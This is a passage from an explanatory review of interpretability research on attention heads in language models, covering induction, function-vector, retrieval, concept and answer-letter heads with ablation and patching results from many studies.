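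### The induction circuit

Suppose a text begins "lamp seven cloud river lamp". A model can predict that "seven" comes next because "seven" followed "lamp" earlier, even though the word would be unlikely there in ordinary English. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability to certain attention heads in small models with two layers of heads and no MLPs, and called them induction heads.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At "seven", the previous-token head reads from the token just before and adds the information that it was "lamp". At the second "lamp", the induction head forms a query from "lamp". This query matches the key at "seven" because the key now includes the information that "lamp" came before. The induction head therefore reads from "seven", and its OV circuit raises the logit for "seven". In a one-layer model, no head could have added "lamp"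 to the key at "seven", so the query would not match it.

Researchers write the rule that induction heads follow as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Any tokens can fill A and B, so the rule has the role-filler independence usually associated with abstract mechanisms. It is also literal token matching, since the two As must be the same token and the output is a copy of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads follow regularities in the prompt rather than in the training data, so they can work on text unlike anything they were trained on. An induction head is therefore a pattern matcher, but it doesn't depend on which words usually occur together.

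The standard test uses random tokens, where knowledge of which words go together is no help. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, drew 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. They then scored every head:

prefix-matching score = average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats

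In the open model Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, and a few reached 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova treat the score as a proxy because it measures only where a head attends. They did not check whether each head copies the tokens it attends to or depends on a previous-token head.

### How much answers depend on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also drive much of in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt, for instance from a few worked examples, without further training.

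Crosbie and Shutova tested this by removing heads. In one task, the prompt shows ten strings of letters, labelled "Foo" if they follow a pattern such as X H X H and "Bar" if they are random, and the model has to label another string. For the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average output, and they did the same for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent; guessing gives about 50.

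| Pattern | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| V D D D | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| X B V B X | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

One per cent of this model's heads is only about ten heads, and without them the model lost most of what it had learned about letter patterns from the examples. The effect was smaller in InternLM2-20B, where accuracy on the first pattern fell from 88.1% to 73.4%.

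The word pairs test whether heads also match by category. A fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") is labeled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") is labeled "Bar". At the end of "grape", one of the induction heads attended to words that had followed other fruits, so it was matching on category as well as on the exact word. Crosbie and Shutova then kept the heads but blocked their attention to anything that had followed a token of the same category. In most settings this hurt Llama-3-8B about as much as removing the heads, and it hurt InternLM2-20B more.

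Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came to a very different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose output seems to encode which task the examples show, such as giving a country's capital. To find FV heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, then inserted this average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled:

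FV score = probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it

Across twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads had no members in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But a typical FV head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, and vice versa, so removing induction heads might do damage only because some of them also work as FV heads. To check, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still did considerable harm.

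Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate the two kinds, so some of their induction heads may also have been FV heads. Their blocking experiment can't rule this out, because it also blocked the answers in the examples, which is where the heads with the largest effects mostly read from, according to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). But overlap may not be the whole explanation, since few heads were on both lists in Yin and Steinhardt's models. The difference in tasks probably matters too. "Foo" and "Bar" appear repeatedly in Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, so a head can supply the answer by copying. Yin and Steinhardt say the right answer isn't in the prompt in their tasks, so a head that only copies can contribute little.

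Which heads matter more also depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Long texts repeat names and phrases, and induction heads can exploit this repetition.

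Some FV heads may start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points in training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and FV heads after about 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from FV to induction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex FV mechanism. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores, and nobody has tested whether blocking induction during training would keep FV heads from forming.

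### From exact tokens to meaning

On ordinary text, most heads do not follow the simple [A][B] rule, and those that do are sensitive to more than one token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B attended as it read passages from four novels. Only 1.7% of the attention went to a token that had followed the last occurrence of the current one. (The figure leaves out "sink" tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, where heads put attention that has almost no effect on the output.)

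Oskin also measured whether longer repeats attract more attention. Suppose the current text ends in "near the old mill" and an earlier sentence contains "past the old mill stood". "Stood" follows a three-token match, "the old mill". If the earlier sentence had contained "a new mill stood", the match would be one token, "mill". A token after a one-token match received 1.71 times a head's average attention at the same distance, a token after a two-token match 3.80 times, and a token after a longer match about 4.6 times. For one head in the middle of the model, the figures were 21 times after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match. Giving longer matches more weight makes sense for predicting text, because a longer match is better evidence that the same continuation will follow.

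Word overlap can't explain how some heads choose among earlier occurrences of the current word. Oskin identified 16 heads that read from such an occurrence, and predicted the model's next token by copying whatever followed the occurrence they read from. This improved agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points over a forecast from word statistics. Choosing the occurrence with the longest matching run of words, or by one of three similar rules, improved it by at most 0.96 points. In one passage, the heads helped complete "to pay the" with "coach", from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. Many earlier phrases end in "the", so the heads must have used something besides the matching word, possibly the topic of the scene. Oskin didn't remove any heads, so these results don't show whether the model depends on them.

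Ablations show a split between copying tokens and copying meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, even words made of several tokens. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer, for example, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The team patched heads just before the word began and measured whether this raised the probability of its second token, "ax", one step later. A head that copies one token at a time would promote only "w", so one that also promotes "ax" is probably carrying information about the whole word. For comparison, they identified token induction heads by measuring which heads promote the next token in a random sequence.

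When the next word is "windowpane", token heads tend to read from its first token and concept heads from its last, where the model has processed the whole word. Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head while Llama-2-7B continued lists of ten words.

| Task | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Little effect | Fails |
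| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Gets much worse | Little effect |

The model can still copy English words when either kind of head is removed, because the other kind can copy them too. When 32 token heads were removed, the model began to paraphrase text it was supposed to repeat. For example, "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote a shorter expression that did the same thing.

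The output of concept heads also worked across languages. When the team took it from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt for "child" and inserted it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for another word, the model tended to write the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that later parts of the model can express in different languages.

The division between token heads and concept heads isn't complete. Some heads in Llama-2-7B read from both the next token and the end of the next word. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest FV head. Feucht and colleagues also cite work on symbolic induction heads, which complete patterns of abstract variables. All these heads continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, but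 the repeated element can be an identical token, a meaning or a role.

### Retrieval heads and literal copying

Finding a fact in a long document requires a similar kind of copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked about it. One such sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. As in the LOCOS comparison, a head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token while the model writes it:

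retrieval score = number of the sentence's tokens that the head copies / number of tokens in the sentence

Wu and colleagues called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In each model they tested, between 3% and 6% of heads qualified. In one version of Llama-2-7B, twelve retrieval heads copied at least part of the sentence in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". Removing the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the task below 50%, while removing random heads did much less harm. Models with some retrieval heads removed might mention the sandwich but not the park, and with more removed they made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In the one model tested on other tasks, removing retrieval heads also hurt performance on questions about recent news articles and on written-out reasoning,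 but had little effect on answers the model gave directly from memory.

This criterion checks for literal copying, but it doesn't test how the head found the text. A head could find the sentence by its topic and still copy it word for word. The score also misses a head that finds the right sentence but contributes to an answer in different words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises this objection, and the LOCOS comparison confirmed that important heads can have very low copying scores. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still used the literal criterion.

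How a model finds the relevant passage seems to depend on how far back it is. Oskin planted an item in a long text, along with three similar decoys, and asked about it either by name or by a description that shared no content words with the passage. When the item was 1,000 tokens back, descriptions worked at least 90% of the time. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, they worked between 0 and 16% of the time in every model tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Naming the item still worked about 90% of the time at 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B and at 128,000 in the largest model. A model asked about "the pet" could therefore find a nearby passage about a cat, but it usually needed the word "cat" to find a distant one. These results are compatible with the LOCOS tests, in which models did find facts by meaning, because those tests used texts of at most 5,000 tokens.

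### The indirect-object circuit

Several kinds of matching work together in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task from the previous section. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this circuit in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. A model could solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that seem to carry out this procedure.

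| Heads | Where they act | Where they read | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | The name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | "John" came just before |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | The same as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | Last word, "to" | Second "John" | Less attention to "John" in the next step |
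| Name mover | Last word, "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |

Induction heads would ordinarily predict "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first one. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

The circuit starts by matching two identical tokens, but it mostly passes on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with their output on other sentences. The logit difference hardly changed when those sentences repeated a different name in the same position. When the position information was different, the logit difference fell almost as much as when the team patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. The S-inhibition heads also pass on the name, but this has a smaller effect. The name movers then copy whichever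 name they read. When the team passed names directly through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the five most favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was set to its average. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst sets produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore explains the intact model well on these sentences, but it leaves out parts that can matter when other heads are removed.

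*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that the larger GPT-2 Medium uses many of the same heads for this task and a quite different one. In the second task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy one of several candidates. In the sentence about the drink, the repeat marks the name to avoid, but in the colour task the repeated "pencil" helps the model find the right colour.

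GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active but didn't favour any colour. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues forced attention to the two wrong colours in these heads and in one that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The increase alone is weak evidence, because the experimenters had selected the wrong answers for the heads to attend to. But the name movers, which the team hadn't altered, also began to attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit in the first task. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works for colours as well as names.

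### Prompts on which the procedure should fail

If the model drops every repeated name, it should be unable to choose when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Knowing the circuit had helped the team find a weakness, but the model still chose correctly far more often than chance.

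To study how it does this, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) compared the logit differences of the whole model, the original circuit and a new circuit they traced for each kind of prompt (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
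| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, on prompts that the circuit's procedure can't solve. The test itself caused this result. To run the circuit alone, the experimenters replace every connection outside it with an average. The circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats, but none from the second "Mary", because the original prompts had no second "Mary". The replacement therefore hides the repetition of "Mary" and leaves "John" as the only name to avoid. A circuit can thus score well on new prompts for a reason unrelated to how the model solves them.

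The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original and added only connections from the extra mentions of Mary, ten for each mention. In the whole model, the heads detect both repeats and partly work against the right answer, which explains why the model does worse. Wang and colleagues had described the individual heads fairly accurately, but the rule "drop every repeated name" oversimplified their combined effect.

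Something else must make the model favour Mary. Two of the four S-inhibition heads read mostly from the second "John" even when both names repeat, though Nainani and colleagues don't fully explain why. They found that the model does better when Mary's name comes first in the sentence. One previous-token head in an early layer attends much more to whichever name comes first, and the team thinks it helps determine which repeated name the later heads suppress. The order of the names doesn't affect who receives the drink, so on these prompts the model seems to rely partly on an irrelevant cue.

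## The same question in different formats

Copying is enough for most of the tasks in the previous section. Other questions require the model to apply a relation, such as "opposite of", to a new word. The same relation can appear in several formats. A prompt might list "hot → cold" and "big → small" and end with "clean →", list similar pairs in French, or give lettered options for each word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, say that a network represents a relation abstractly if

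f(t(x)) = f(x) for every *t*

where *x* is a prompt that expresses the relation, *t* is any change that preserves it, such as translation, and *f* is the network's internal representation. A representation that meets this condition is invariant to format. Researchers can test each head for it by changing the format and comparing the head's outputs.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a format can make a question easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the relation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that removing the answer options from questions in GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, lowered average accuracy across 11 models from 66% to 51%. Guessing could explain most of that gap, since a model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%. Options can also lower accuracy. On a pattern-completion task discussed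 below, Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.0% on open-ended questions and 68.5% when the prompt listed four possible answers.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple → fruit"), cause and effect ("rain → wet"), translation, past tense and plural. For each relation, they made 50 prompts in each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. They ran all 1,050 prompts through two Llama and two Qwen models and ranked the attention heads in two ways.

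For one ranking, the researchers used activation patching to find function vector (FV) heads, much as Yin and Steinhardt did. The corrupted prompts contained no consistent relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". The researchers averaged each head's effect on the right answer over all relations and formats. The sum of the top heads' outputs is a function vector.

The other ranking used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head, the researchers recorded the output at the last position of every prompt. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A second table contained a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair. A head's score is the rank correlation between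 the two tables:

concept score = Spearman's ρ (output similarities, same-relation table)

The score is high if the pairs with the most similar outputs tend to be those with the same relation. The following invented example has two relations, two formats and two heads.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
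| Category open-ended, category multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Concept score | | 0.83 | −0.21 |

Head A groups prompts by relation and scores 0.83, the highest possible with these six pairs. Head B groups them by format. The highest-scoring heads are called concept vector (CV) heads, and the sum of their outputs is a concept vector. This score doesn't measure whether a head affects the answer, and the patching score doesn't measure whether the head's output is consistent.

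The two rankings picked out almost entirely different heads. The last column gives the average overlap between two random lists of 100 heads.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the strongest effects are therefore not the most invariant ones. But the lists of 100 overlap about three to seven times as much as random lists would, so the two properties are related.

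Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Concept vectors therefore also keep some information about format. The researchers selected the concept-vector heads for grouping prompts by relation, so the vectors do this as expected. Tests in which the vectors change the model's answers are better evidence, because the selection didn't guarantee their result.

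### Steering the answer to "salty"

For such a test, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mix two tasks. One prompt contains three antonym pairs and two English-to-French translations, and ends with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gives a 49% probability to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The researchers took function and concept vectors from antonym prompts in each format, multiplied them by a fixed number and added them to the residual stream at the last position. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

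| Format the vector came from | With a function vector | With a concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The bracket begins answers such as "(d)" in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors therefore encoded the format along with the relation, or instead of it, while the concept vectors promoted English antonyms every time.

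This example is favourable because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the intervention. Across all the relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so they seem to carry the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

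Concept vectors have little effect if the prompt doesn't already contain the relation. In the 2025 study, adding an antonym function vector to a prompt without examples made Llama 3.1 70B give the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 2% for a concept vector. Concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts also had almost no effect in that study, even when the prompt contained antonyms. The later results are better, but the method's success depends on how researchers choose and scale the vectors.

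In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues also found no head that represented "next" or "previous" in the same way across lists of days, rows of letters and rows of words. The best concept score for these relations was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. The model still answered 98% of the ordinary list questions correctly, and 62% of the questions about made-up rows. They conclude that the model probably uses different strategies for different lists. They add that RSA tests for a simple geometric pattern and could miss a more complicated shared representation.

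### The same heads can write different things

When the format changes, the model could use different heads, or the same heads could produce different output. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another. The heads with the largest effects were mostly the same FV heads as before, and none of the top five CV heads ever ranked in the top five on this test. Patching output from a multiple-choice prompt could raise the probability of an open-ended answer by up to 23 percentage points on average, but patching in the other direction had an effect of only about 2 points.

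Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were in the top ten for all three formats. Their outputs differed almost completely between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but within multiple choice they tended to group by relation. These heads therefore help with the relation in every format but encode it differently depending on the format, which comparing lists of heads would not have shown.

Instructions and examples seem to engage different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that show country–capital pairs with prompts that ask for a country's capital. Across 50 such tasks, they found the top 20 FV heads for each kind of prompt. The two lists shared seven heads in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the two Llama-3.1-8B models. That overlap is well above chance, but most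 heads were on only one list.

Some of the difference may come from the comparison prompts. To make them, the team shuffled the answers in the examples but replaced the instructions with unrelated text or an instruction for another task, so it was searching for slightly different things in the two cases. The lists of heads for instructions hardly changed when the team varied the length of the instructions or the type of comparison text, so random variation in the search is unlikely to explain the difference. Adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding either one, though in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

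### A comparison with human brain activity

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used a task in which the relation is a pattern, such as AAABAAA followed by B. For example, a model given "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" has to answer "risk". They filled eight patterns with English words, German words or symbols, and presented them with or without a list of possible answers. Any word can take any place, so a head can't recognise a pattern from its vocabulary. This makes the task a stricter test of abstraction than the seven verbal relations, some of which a head could partly recognise from the words, since past-tense prompts, for example, contain only verbs.

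People had done the same task with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity (EEG). The team averaged the activity at 17 electrodes over the front of the scalp during the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze landed on an item. It then used RSA to give each attention head a brain score, which is high if the patterns that produce similar brain activity also produce similar outputs from the head. The comparison uses only 28 pairs of patterns, averaged over the whole group, and the brain activity may reflect attention or difficulty as well as reasoning.

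The researchers also gave each head a concept score and a patching score, and for most models they estimated the patching score by attribution patching. They then zeroed the outputs of heads in order of each score and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random heads. The figures are averages over 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Heads removed first | Peak accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at the peak |
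|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score (FV) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score (CV) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Resemblance to the brain was a poor guide to which heads mattered most. Brain scores had almost no correlation with patching scores in any model. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33.

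Many of the brain-like heads attended in one of two ways. "Repetition heads" read mainly from repeated items, and "novelty heads" read mainly from the item that appears only once. People also tended to look at the items that novelty heads read from. Yet removing 800 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads usually brought it below 50%. The item that appears once is the correct answer in five of the eight patterns, so novelty heads often read from the answer without doing much to produce it, and judging them by their attention alone would overstate their importance.

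The FV heads that were important for open-ended questions were also important for multiple-choice ones. For the comparison across models, Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads on open-ended questions but measured the damage on multiple-choice questions, where the loss was large. The models answered these multiple-choice questions with a word from the list, so the result may not hold when they have to give a letter.

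### Do the invariant heads affect answers?

The loss of 20.7 points seems to conflict with *Causality ≠ Invariance*, which concluded that CV heads don't appear to drive the model's answers. Different methods probably explain part of the discrepancy. Patching adds a single head's output to a prompt that no longer contains the relation, so a head that only strengthens a relation already in the prompt would have no effect. Concept vectors behave this way in steering. Pinier and colleagues started with intact prompts and removed many heads together, so they could detect this strengthening effect.

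They also removed far more heads than the earlier study compared. In Llama-3.1-70B, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, many of which must have had only moderate concept scores. The longer list may also include an unusually large number of FV heads, since the top 100 CV and FV heads overlapped more than chance in the earlier study. Pinier and colleagues did not report removing CV heads while sparing FV heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did for induction heads. They also did not match the random heads to the CV heads by layer. Llama-3.1-70B's top 150 CV heads were all between layers 22 and 39 of 80, and removing many heads from neighbouring layers may be especially harmful anywhere in the model.

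The CV heads probably contribute to answers, but some of the 20.7-point loss may not be due to their invariance. Opiełka and colleagues had suggested that CV heads might detect a relation that FV heads then act on, or might only be a backup. Removing a backup should do no harm while the main heads are intact, so the new result suggests that CV heads are more than a backup, unless the loss came from FV heads on the same list.

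A model can also represent a relation correctly and still answer wrongly. The 2025 study found correct concept vectors on prompts that the model got wrong. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier trained on the outputs of later CV heads could still identify the pattern on every trial.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

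Most multiple-choice tests require a letter, so the model has to choose an option and then work out which letter goes with it. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a model can have some ability to choose the right option but still fail to give its letter. They tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, a benchmark with four options per question. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of questions correctly when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the team scored the text of each option instead. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 68% correctly with letters and 65% with option text.

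In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can choose the right answer letter when they don't need to recall the answer. They used questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All their models answered perfectly in words, but some could not reliably give the letter for "yellow". Olmo 7B went from near-random to near-perfect at giving the letter between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while still doing badly on harder tests.

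Finding the letter is harder than it looks, because heads can only read from the current position and earlier ones. In "(B) grey", the letter comes before the option's text, so the vector at "B" can't contain anything about "grey". A head therefore can't find the right letter just by looking for one whose vector contains the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues propose the following solution for Chinchilla:

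- *Content Gatherer heads*, acting at the last position, read from the text of the right option and pass on information about which option it is.
- *Correct Letter heads* use this information to form a query that roughly means "second item in the list". The query matches the key at "B", and the heads copy "B" to the output.

The team found good evidence for each kind of head but didn't verify every connection. To test what the Correct Letter heads match, they reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions and changed the prompts. Replacing line breaks with semicolons or full stops made no significant difference. When random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. When numbers replaced the letters, the heads contributed almost nothing, and Chinchilla did poorly. The heads therefore seem to match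 partly on an item's place in the list and partly on the familiar letters. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes heads that choose a label by the meaning of its option rather than its place, so models may differ in how they choose.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found an even clearer effect of unusual letters. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen models gave some probability to A, B, C or D in their middle layers, although none of these was a label in the prompt. The models switched abruptly to the correct letters in a later layer, which was layer 29 of 32 in Olmo. They didn't do this with the labels 1 to 4.

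Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when each step happens. They trained linear classifiers on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered school science questions. Just after the last option, a classifier could predict which option the model would choose. To test whether this information concerned the option or its letter, they shuffled the letters and left the options in place. The classifier could still identify the position of the model's choice, but not its letter. Close to the answer, classifiers could identify the letter but no longer the position.

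They then changed these signals to see which ones affected the answer. One signal, at the line break after each option, indicated whether that option was right. Moving it to a different option restored 75% to 87% of the difference in the logit for that option's letter in Llama, and 38% to 45% in Qwen. The signal resembles the "correct answer" feature that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the last option, classifiers could easily read which option had won, but changing that information had almost no effect. The same kind of change at the final bracket, just before the letter, had a large effect. Wong and colleagues studied the residual stream as a whole and left for later work the question of which heads carry out the two steps.

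A head can control the answer without working it out. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that they normally answered correctly and added a passage arguing for a wrong option. Restoring the normal output of one or a few middle-layer heads recovered much of the right answer's probability. The team calls these decision heads and found that they only copy the identity of whichever option they read from. Earlier heads read keywords in the passage and change a signal at the options, which redirects the decision heads. The team found the same mechanism in models from four families.

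### What sensitivity to format implies

Some dependence on format is inevitable, because the heads must promote "cold" in one format, "froid" in another, and a bracket and a letter in a third. Patching scores heads by how much they raise the probability of the required token, so it is likely to find heads close to the output. A function vector taken from French prompts promoted French words for "sweet" after the English word "salty". These words are in the wrong language, but promoting them would be hard without some representation of "opposite". Opiełka and colleagues describe this as the output changing with the format (equivariance) rather than staying the same (invariance).

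The required token doesn't fully explain the difference, though. When the same team had Llama 3.1 70B answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, the function vectors still grouped by format. Choosing from a list and producing a word from memory are different computations, even if a person would use the same knowledge for both. Using different internal signals for them doesn't show that the model matches wording, and the model could still represent the relation abstractly.

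The results with unusual letters are better evidence of surface matching. Replacing A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X changes only arbitrary labels, so a fully abstract mechanism should treat both sets alike. But both Chinchilla's Correct Letter heads and Olmo's middle layers favoured the usual letters. In the cases that Wiegreffe and colleagues examined, Olmo still normally reached the right label by its last layers, so the model had both a bias tied to particular tokens and a procedure that could correct it.

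How much a change in wording matters also depends on the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 32 variants of four tasks. Some tasks had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other, but arithmetic and sequence completion had no such pairs.

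## Logic and rule tasks with arbitrary content

Researchers vary a question's format to test whether a head represents a relation the same way each time. They can also change its content to test whether the head depends on what the model knows about the things involved. The strictest content tests fill a rule with random letters or word pieces, so that word associations don't help. These tasks have produced the best evidence for abstract mechanisms in attention heads.

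### One sequence, three kinds of head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the open model Llama 3 70B two complete lines of random tokens and a third line to finish:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

The lines follow the rule ABA, so the right answer is "ks". Other prompts followed the rule ABB, as in "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege". Under that rule, the answer to the same last line would be "ixe". The model was right 95% of the time, whereas copying one of the last line's two tokens at random would give 50%.

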